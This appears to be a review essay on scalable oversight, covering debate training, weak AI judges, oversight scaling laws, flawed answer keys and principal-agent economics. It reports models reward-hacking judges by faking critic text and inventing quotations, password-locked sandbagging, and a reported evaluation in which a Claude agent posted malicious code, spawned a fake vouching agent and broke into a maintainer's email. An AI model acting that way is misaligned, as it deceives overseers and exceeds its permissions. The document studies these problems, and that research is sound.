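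The models were small by today's standards, with about 7 billion weights each, and the evaluators had little time. With more time or better tools, they might have found many of the errors. But companies that collect large numbers of ratings cannot spend hours on each one, and newer models can produce errors that are harder to find.

Training against a weak judge can also make a system less accurate. Suppose a model can write its solutions in two styles. It makes fewer mistakes if it shows every step, but the judge finds the remaining mistakes easier to spot:

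| Style | Right answers | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows every step | 70% | 90% | 30% | 72% |
| Brief and confident | 60% | 95% | 70% | 85% |

If *a* is the model's accuracy, *t* the share of right answers that the judge accepts and *f* the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, the model's average reward is

*a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × *f*.

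Training reinforces the brief style, so approval rises by 13 points while accuracy falls by 10. If the judge accepted fewer than 37.5% of the wrong answers in the brief style, the careful style would be approved more often. A judge can therefore judge most of the model's current answers correctly and still make the model worse, because training shifts the model toward the kinds of answer the judge wrongly accepts.

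### Debate during training

A weaker AI judge can also improve a stronger model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which uses an AI model's verdicts instead of people's. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve 66.7% of the test problems. The model being trained initially solved slightly fewer but had more potential.

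The researchers compared three sources of reward. In the first, the judge read the model's solution and decided whether the answer was right. In the second, the judge also read a criticism of the solution. The same model wrote the solutions and the criticisms, and training rewarded it for persuading the judge in each role. The third source was the correct answers, and training on them shows roughly how well the model could do with a perfect judge.

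| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on test problems | What happened with further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy held up |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

With or without the critic, the model came to solve more problems than the judge could. This is correction, since a less capable model's verdicts improved the same system's work. Much of the improvement was probably elicitation, because the judge could not have taught the model to solve problems that the judge itself could not solve.

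The improvement did not last when the judge worked alone. The model learned to add text written to look as if it came from the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every solution. The judge's own analysis shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. As in weak-to-strong training, a developer would need correct answers to know when to stop training. The critic raised peak accuracy by 2 points, but its main benefit was therefore to keep accuracy high for longer.

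The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, so the researchers limited it to 50 to 150 words. The limit kept the contest balanced but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues expect critics to learn to fool the judge unless developers add a restriction like this.

They also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words. The model learned to exploit the weaker judge faster, and the critic began to invent quotations from the solution. Letting the model reply to the criticism offset much of the damage. The researchers also asked the judge to choose the better of two solutions, as developers often ask human raters to do. The model learned to exploit these comparisons even faster than verdicts on single solutions.

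Weaker judges were also easier to exploit in other experiments. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that models in training exploited weaker judges faster than stronger judges from the same model family. It also describes an experiment by Zhou in which a model's solutions to school mathematics problems passed the judge more often while their accuracy did not change. The same errors fooled judges from other families, so a second AI judge may not detect them.

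A model can improve while its judge becomes less accurate. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions before a weaker judge. As the critic, the model learned to attack correct solutions in strong language. In one version of the debate, it agreed with the solution at first, then condemned it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, but the solver's accuracy kept rising.

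This can happen because training depends on which of the solver's attempts receive higher rewards than others. A judge that accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones rejects most correct solutions, but it still rewards correct solutions at a higher rate than wrong ones. Wells and colleagues ran each version of the training with only one random seed, so chance may have affected the results. They regard the results as an early sign that the method might work. The results suggest that a judge's accuracy alone is an imperfect guide to whether training on its verdicts will help.

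Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, used selection as a low-compute substitute for training. They had a model write up to 20 answers to each of ten programming questions and kept those the judge was most likely to approve. With the judge alone, choosing from more answers raised approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect, but ten questions are too few for firm conclusions.

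### How large a gap a judge can bridge

Oversight should become harder as the stronger system pulls further ahead. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how much harder by treating oversight as a contest between two models. They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. If the weaker player's rating is *D* points below the stronger one's, the weaker player's expected share of wins, ignoring draws, is

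1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)).

Players with equal ratings each win half their games. A player rated 100 points below the opponent wins about 36% of games, and one rated 400 points below wins about 9%.

A model's general Elo rating need not match its skill at a particular kind of oversight. Engels and colleagues therefore had models of different strengths play four games and estimated how performance in each depended on general ability. They then applied these estimates to a process in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger model. With a general gap of 400 points, they estimated these chances of success:

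| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game in which some players hide their roles | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code, about hidden flaws in programs | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fell further when the overseen systems were stronger. Debate did much better than the other games, with a success rate of 51.7%, but if the judge has to choose between two sides, guessing would be right half the time. The judge may therefore have learned very little.

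These figures also depend on the rules of the games. In a game, the stronger model always tries to win, whereas an AI system at work may be honest, careless or deceptive depending on the task. An overseer outside a game can take more time, run software checks or ask for another opinion. The games also measure detection and provide little evidence about correction, because the overseer wins by catching the stronger model or reaching the right verdict, and the model does not learn to do better work as a result.

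A single rating also doesn't show what kind of advantage the stronger system has. In the debates about stories, a judge could do well even though the debaters knew much more, because the debaters could show genuine quotations. An equally large gap in mathematical skill might be much harder to overcome.

### When the answer key is wrong

All these experiments rely on known answers, which become a less reliable standard as AI systems improve. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked experts for 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with a definite answer. A typical problem would take a leading specialist about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using web search and software tools, solved 49 of the 50.

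The model's score at first appeared lower because the researchers had marked several more answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had contributed the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, all of those answers turned out to be right.

Older tests contain many such errors. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports a review of 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test that experts wrote to be very difficult. The reviewers examined 98 questions on which the model's answer had been marked wrong. They attributed 86 of these rejections to errors in the test, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model. Without the 86 faulty questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 47% to 79%. Reviewers also found errors in 30 questions from another set of 50 about the physics of materials.

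As a system improves, a larger share of its answers marked wrong will be right. Suppose an answer key is wrong on 10 of 100 problems, at random, and no wrong answer matches the key. A model that solves 50 problems will have about 5 right answers marked wrong, along with its 50 wrong answers. A model that solves 98 will have about 10 right answers marked wrong, along with its 2 wrong answers. About 9% of the first model's answers marked wrong are right, compared with about 83% of the second's.

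If developers train the better model on those marks, most of the answers the training discourages will be correct. As with a weak supervisor's labels, scattered mistakes probably do less harm than a mistake the model can learn to copy, such as experts repeatedly using the wrong formula for a certain kind of problem.

The physicists limited this problem by going back to the experts when the model and the answer key disagreed. Developers could do the same before using a bad mark in training. This doesn't catch cases where the model and the key make the same mistake, because they don't disagree. It also requires experts who can still work out which answer is right, as the experts in *TheoPhysEval* could once the model's answer had given them a reason to check their own work.

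## Whether the evidence about people carries over to AI systems

Economists and AI researchers have argued since at least 2019 about how much of people's experience with human experts applies to AI systems.

### A child monarch with clever ministers

Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes what might go wrong as AI systems improve. A system can learn by trial and error how to persuade someone to vote for a candidate, because a vote is easy to measure, but it cannot learn how to help the person decide well in the same way. Christiano feared that people would gradually lose control of society as AI systems became very good at pursuing whatever was easy to measure, and that some systems would start to seek influence for themselves.

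The economist Robin Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, replied that the large literature on principals and agents does not support this fear. Economists have found that agents are harder to manage when more of their actions are hidden, when results are noisier and when agents can easily coordinate. They have not found that smarter agents are harder to manage, all else equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and even then the principal's losses are usually modest. Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old monarch who needs ministers to run the kingdom, and suspects that the child would do better with smarter ones.

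Hanson thinks losses probably grow in proportion to the value of the work. Suppose a minister raises $1 million a year for the crown and wastes or pockets 10% of it, leaving $900,000. A minister who raises $2 million and loses the same share leaves $1.8 million. The monarch is worse off with the abler minister only if that minister loses more than 55%. But this argument is about choosing a minister, and it doesn't show whether the monarch could improve a minister's work.

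In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, Armstrong objects that economists study agents restrained by strong institutions, while a powerful enough agent may be able to ignore the contract. His example is Edward V of England, who became king at 12 in 1483 and lost the throne within three months to his uncle and protector, Richard III. Other child monarchs fared better, such as Louis XIV of France, who became king at four and took charge of the government at 22 when his chief minister died. A commenter on Armstrong's post proposed checking whether child monarchs lost their thrones more often than adults did. That would be more informative than famous examples, although children also had fewer allies of their own, which could explain a difference.

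### Two papers with a weaker principal

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, searched for economic models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. They found only two papers, even after asking several contract theorists for help. Economists who study limited reasoning usually assume that the agent is the one with the limits, such as a customer whom a shrewd company exploits. Most models with the perfectly rational agents Hanson describes therefore also assume perfectly rational principals.

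Economists also usually assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. Carlier and Davidson mention an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a machine to make the oceans less acidic. The machine finds a chemical reaction that works but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air, and everyone suffocates. The microeconomist Daniel Garrett told them that anyone could write a model in which a principal unknowingly rewards an agent for killing everyone. He suggested that economists may have paid little attention to such cases because the conclusion follows so directly from the assumptions.

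Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario did not require unusually large losses from delegation. In economics, agency rents are what agents gain beyond the minimum they would accept to do the work. AI systems could earn ordinary rents while making people richer, then later use their accumulated influence in a conflict with people. Economic models cover the size of the rents, but not what agents do with them.

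In the comments, Hanson answered that he had only said anyone who thinks the AI case is radically different should have to argue for it. He added that critics can dismiss any theory by listing its unproven assumptions. Employers already overlook many things their employees could do, he argued, and if models that ignore this explained real workplaces badly, economists would have had good reason to write better ones. Carlier and Davidson replied that the economists they had consulted thought models that include these overlooked options would teach them little. Hanson responded that the conclusions of the supply and demand model also follow directly from its assumptions, and people still find it useful.

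Hanson is right that human principals are often unaware of what their agents might do. Holmstrom and Milgrom's homeowner, for example, is in trouble if the contractor finds a way to finish on time that the homeowner did not foresee. But economists have hardly studied large gaps in reasoning, so they can't have found that such gaps are harmless. The literature gives little reason to expect either disaster or safety when the agent is far more capable than the principal.

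### Choosing an expert without expertise

Wentworth argues in the essay *What Money Cannot Buy* (2020) that people who lack expertise often cannot select an expert, let alone correct one. One example is Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox in 1774. That same year, an English farmer protected his wife and sons from the disease by infecting them with cowpox. The king could have paid any price for this knowledge, but he had no way to distinguish it from countless quacks' remedies.

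Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, applies this to a plan that several AI companies favour, to have AI systems work out how to make later systems safe. Wentworth compares the people involved to the client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert cannot get the client to see that this is impossible. A less scrupulous expert could draw something that pleases the client and hide its flaws. If the client never notices, trial and error doesn't help, because nobody knows there is anything to fix.

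Wentworth quotes the programmer and investor Paul Graham on what Graham calls the design paradox. A company whose managers lack taste cannot make beautiful products just by hiring a great designer, because the managers won't recognise one. Graham blames this for ugly American cars. But car buyers can see that a car is ugly, and poor sales may eventually persuade the company to try another designer. The paradox is more serious when customers cannot judge the product either, as with a credence good.

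The main reply is that people can often judge work they could not have produced. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, wrote in 2022 that "evaluation is easier than generation", citing choosing consumer products and reviewing academic papers as examples. Leike hoped to build a system just capable enough to do useful alignment research, whose results people could evaluate. A review published alongside Wentworth's essay argues similarly that if people could not recognise good ideas they had not thought of themselves, nobody who solved the alignment problem could convince anyone else of the solution. The reviewer still worries that a reckless company might consult its own AI system and follow a reckless plan.

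Non-experts also often work productively with experts. But in the clearest cases, they relied on something besides their own opinion of the work. The Indian mills recorded which looms produced faulty cloth, New York State counted deaths after heart surgery, and anyone can check a proof with Lean. Without such a check, Wentworth's warning fits the evidence better. Training models on human approval barely improved the accuracy of their answers to story questions, yet evaluators accepted many more of the wrong answers. An impostor can also pass many tests of forecasting ability unless the tester compares rival forecasters.

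Wentworth does not think people need complete expertise. Someone who understands part of the problem will catch some errors that a novice would miss. Better tools can help too. Pilots of one bomber kept retracting the landing gear by mistake because its lever was identical to the one for the wing flaps, until someone put a small rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever. But the designer of such a tool has to know which mistakes people are likely to make, so it takes an expert to build a good one.

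### Retraining, copying and starting again

AI developers can change an agent far more directly than an employer can. In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that this makes AI systems easier to shape than children. Parents can only influence a child's brain from outside, while developers can read and adjust every number inside a model. Developers can also return to an earlier copy if training makes the model worse. But they may not understand the numbers they can read, and their direct control also lets training do harm. A surgeon can ignore a patient's bad suggestion, but training moves a model toward whatever behavior is rewarded.

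Correcting an AI model can do more good or more harm than correcting a person, because the model can be copied. When St Peter's Hospital in Albany found out why its emergency patients were dying, its surgeons changed what they did, but surgeons elsewhere would have had to learn the lesson for themselves. A developer who corrects a model can install the new version everywhere at once, along with any unnoticed error the correction introduced.

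Carlier and Davidson suggest that competition between AI systems could reduce agency rents, because copying a system is much easier than training another human worker. They quote a paper on rents in which a principal could hold an auction among otherwise identical agents and choose the one with the smallest incentive problem. But exact copies of one model would all have the same incentive problem, so the auction would need systems that pursue different goals.

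Principals can also give an AI system the same case many times without the system remembering its earlier attempts. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each yes-or-no question correctly, and its mistakes vary at random from one attempt to the next. The majority answer from 15 attempts will be right about 95% of the time. But if the model always gets the same 30% of questions wrong, the majority answer will be right only 70% of the time. In both cases, taking the majority only selects among the model's answers and doesn't change the model.

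Repetition also makes it easy to look for hidden influences on the model's answers. To find out how one question changed doctors' prescriptions, Currie and her colleagues had to train pairs of actors and send them to clinics. A patient can give an AI system two copies of a medical record that differ only in whether the patient mentions a drug advertisement. If the recommendation changes, something irrelevant has probably influenced it, and the patient can see this without knowing which drug is right. A system that can tell when someone is testing it might behave differently in real use, but inspections of people have the same problem.

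### Licences, liability and several masters

A surgeon who harms patients can lose a licence, a reputation and a lot of money. An AI model has none of these to lose, although the company that sells it has money and a reputation. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's mechanic stays honest because cheating would not be profitable, but a court cannot make a model careful by fining it. People can still sue the company, which then has a reason to correct the model. How well it can do so depends on its own ability to judge the model's work.

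*AI Agents are not ready* argues that AI agents cannot fulfil the duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience that American law imposes on human agents. It adds that trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape what an AI agent does, whereas the law assumes one principal and one agent. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, analyse who might be liable when someone delegates work to such an agent. In 2023 Phelps and Ranson found that agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's aims in a simple online shopping task. A shopper using such an agent cannot retrain the model and may not know whose instructions it is following.

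Carlier and Davidson expect people to stop using AI systems if they find they can't enforce agreements with those systems. A commenter on their post replied that people might continue as long as the visible losses were small compared with the benefits, or might not discover the problem in time. Another commenter thought legal contracts were the wrong comparison, because developers set the system's motives directly through training. The contract then enforces itself, but only if training produced the motives the developers wanted. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares the rewards used in training to an incomplete contract, since neither can specify what to do in every situation. Even if a system consistently maximises something, its developers can't be sure what that is.

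### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

A hospital can ask a second surgeon to examine a patient. When an AI system is better than every available expert, the only equally skilled reviewer may be another AI system, often one trained on much of the same text. Escalation is less useful if both systems tend to make the same mistakes.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues measure how similar two models' mistakes are. They start from the fact that two accurate models will often agree just because both are right. In simplified form, their measure is

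(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Suppose a model and its reviewer each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, they will both be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so they should agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 90%, the measure is 0.22/0.32, or about 0.69. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

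| For every 100 questions | Independent mistakes | Similar mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| The model's errors | 20 | 20 |
| Errors the reviewer disputes | 16 | 5 |
| Errors the reviewer shares | 4 | 15 |

The reviewer is equally accurate in both cases, but disputes fewer than a third as many errors when its mistakes resemble the model's.

Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for those models' accuracy, and that more capable models made more similar mistakes. In another 2025 study, Elliot Kim and colleagues found that when two models on one public leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If models' mistakes continue to become more similar as their capabilities improve, AI reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors just as people come to depend on them more.

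Human experts share mistakes too, because they read the same textbooks and follow the same fashions. Yet second opinions changed the advice given to most of the spinal patients in São Paulo. Developers can try to make AI reviewers more independent by using models from different companies, or by giving the reviewer evidence that the first model didn't have. Using a different company's model doesn't guarantee independence, since solutions that fool one AI judge often fool others. A reviewer that runs the program or checks the original document is more likely to notice the error.

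### A much larger gap

A patient and a surgeon differ in training, but their brains work in much the same way, and most of what the surgeon knows is in books that the patient could study. Field (2026) reports in *‘Sock puppets’* that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compares supervising a much more intelligent AI system to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult. None of the studies of managers, boards or patients examined a gap like that.

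The gap may also grow quickly. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, point out that AI programs went from never having won a match against any professional Go player to never losing one against the best in about a year. Go has clear rules and a clear winner, so progress in other kinds of work may be slower. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the forecaster Ege Erdil sees about a 20% chance that an explosive advance will produce AI systems more competent than any human expert before 2029, while another forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, puts the chance at over 50%.

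A larger capability gap does not weaken every kind of oversight. Freivalds' check catches a wrong matrix product however clever the program that produced it, and Lean applies the same rules to a student's proof as to a superhuman system's. A more capable system is harder to oversee when the judge has to interpret arguments, as in the games that Engels and colleagues studied. The size of the gap therefore matters most for work that nobody can reduce to simple checks, such as deciding whether a research plan is wise.

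Irving described a related effect in Go to 80,000 Hours. A program that trains against an opponent of fixed strength soon learns tricks that work only on that opponent, and then loses badly to a stronger one. Irving, once a strong amateur, noticed the same thing in his own play after too many games against weak opponents. A person can recognise the bad habit and resist it, but a model that learns only from a weak judge's verdicts gets no signal that a habit is bad while the judge keeps rewarding it.

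### Whether the system is trying

Some human experts do worse work than they could, like the Indian doctors who gave better care in their private clinics, and elicitation may be enough to correct this. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and three co-authors tested something similar in AI models by training them to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. A few good demonstrations were often enough to restore the hidden ability without the password, and reinforcement learning often worked when only grades for the models' answers were available. However, these models had learned to underperform in a simple way and did not act to defeat the training.

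An AI system with aims of its own might try to defeat the principal's efforts to improve it. Rauba and colleagues argue that economists already have the tools to study this, since AI agents that secretly pursue their own goals combine hidden information with conflicting aims. In their view, new terms such as "deferred subversion" describe behaviour that economists had already defined. This supports Hanson's view that the AI case is less novel than it looks. But the standard remedy, changing the agent's incentives, works only if the principal knows what the agent wants.

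Christiano has described an AI agent that treated its human overseer as an obstacle. During a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in 2026, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainer got in the way, the agent created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request. It also broke into the maintainer's email, as Field reports. People commit similar fraud, but most human experts have careers and colleagues that make it risky. The case also shows that a principal who counts how many reviewers agree may be counting a single agent twice.

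### Where researchers stood in 2026

In November 2026, Christiano warned an audience in Toronto of a high risk that AI systems would take over within three years. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which he and Hinton now describe as a temporary fix. According to Field, they argue that this training gives a system an incentive to score well, which is different from teaching it to help people. Earlier experiments on reward hacking support the distinction, though they do not show how likely a takeover is.

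In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published days later, Christiano put the risk of a takeover within a year closer to 10% than to 1%. By Patel's summary, Christiano thinks that preventing reward hacking and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. He gives no single current approach more than a 50% chance of keeping a superintelligent system under control, and the hope is that AI systems will find a solution along the way. People would then be in the position of Wentworth's client, having to judge a solution they could not have found themselves.

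Irving also worries about what happens when systems pass human ability. He says he and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, were already disagreeing about this in 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought a model trained on good behaviour would generalise to good behaviour as it grew. Irving expects a sudden change once systems pass human level, because all the training data come from below that level. He recalls that Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from around 2022, learned not to make racist remarks when answering factual questions, but willingly wrote racist poems after researchers also trained it on poetry. Today's models are far stronger than Sparrow and may generalise better, but Irving says they still make many mistakes of this kind.

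The outcome may depend on whether errors shrink or grow as models help to supervise their successors. Suppose each generation passes on 80% of its own flaws to the next. After ten generations, about a tenth of the original flaws would remain. If each generation passed on 120%, the flaws would grow to about six times their original size. Irving thinks either is possible, and hopes that a system close enough to good behaviour would keep correcting itself. Hanson's monarch does not face this problem, because ministers do not usually train their own replacements from scratch.

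Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligent AI for more than two decades, is far more pessimistic. When he and Irving debated scalable oversight in August 2026, Yudkowsky expected that aligning superintelligent systems was beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them, and Irving strongly disagreed (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Irving had co-written a conditional case for optimism, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025), which argues that debate could make training reward the right behaviour if people judge well, if the model doesn't avoid trying good strategies during training, and if someone solves the problem of obfuscated arguments.

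Some researchers think the problem is mostly solved. Pope told the interviewer Liron Shapira, "I honestly think alignment has been basically solved." He has also argued that human evolution, which pessimists often cite, is a poor guide to how AI systems will develop. Optimists can point to current models, which mostly do what people ask, and to the automated researchers that beat Anthropic's staff at weak-to-strong training. Pessimists can reply that people could still check most of this work. Irving's new organisation, Resolution, hopes to make progress without waiting for a superintelligent system. It hopes to do this by designing small experiments that reproduce a particular obstacle and by proving which training methods overcome it in a simplified setting.
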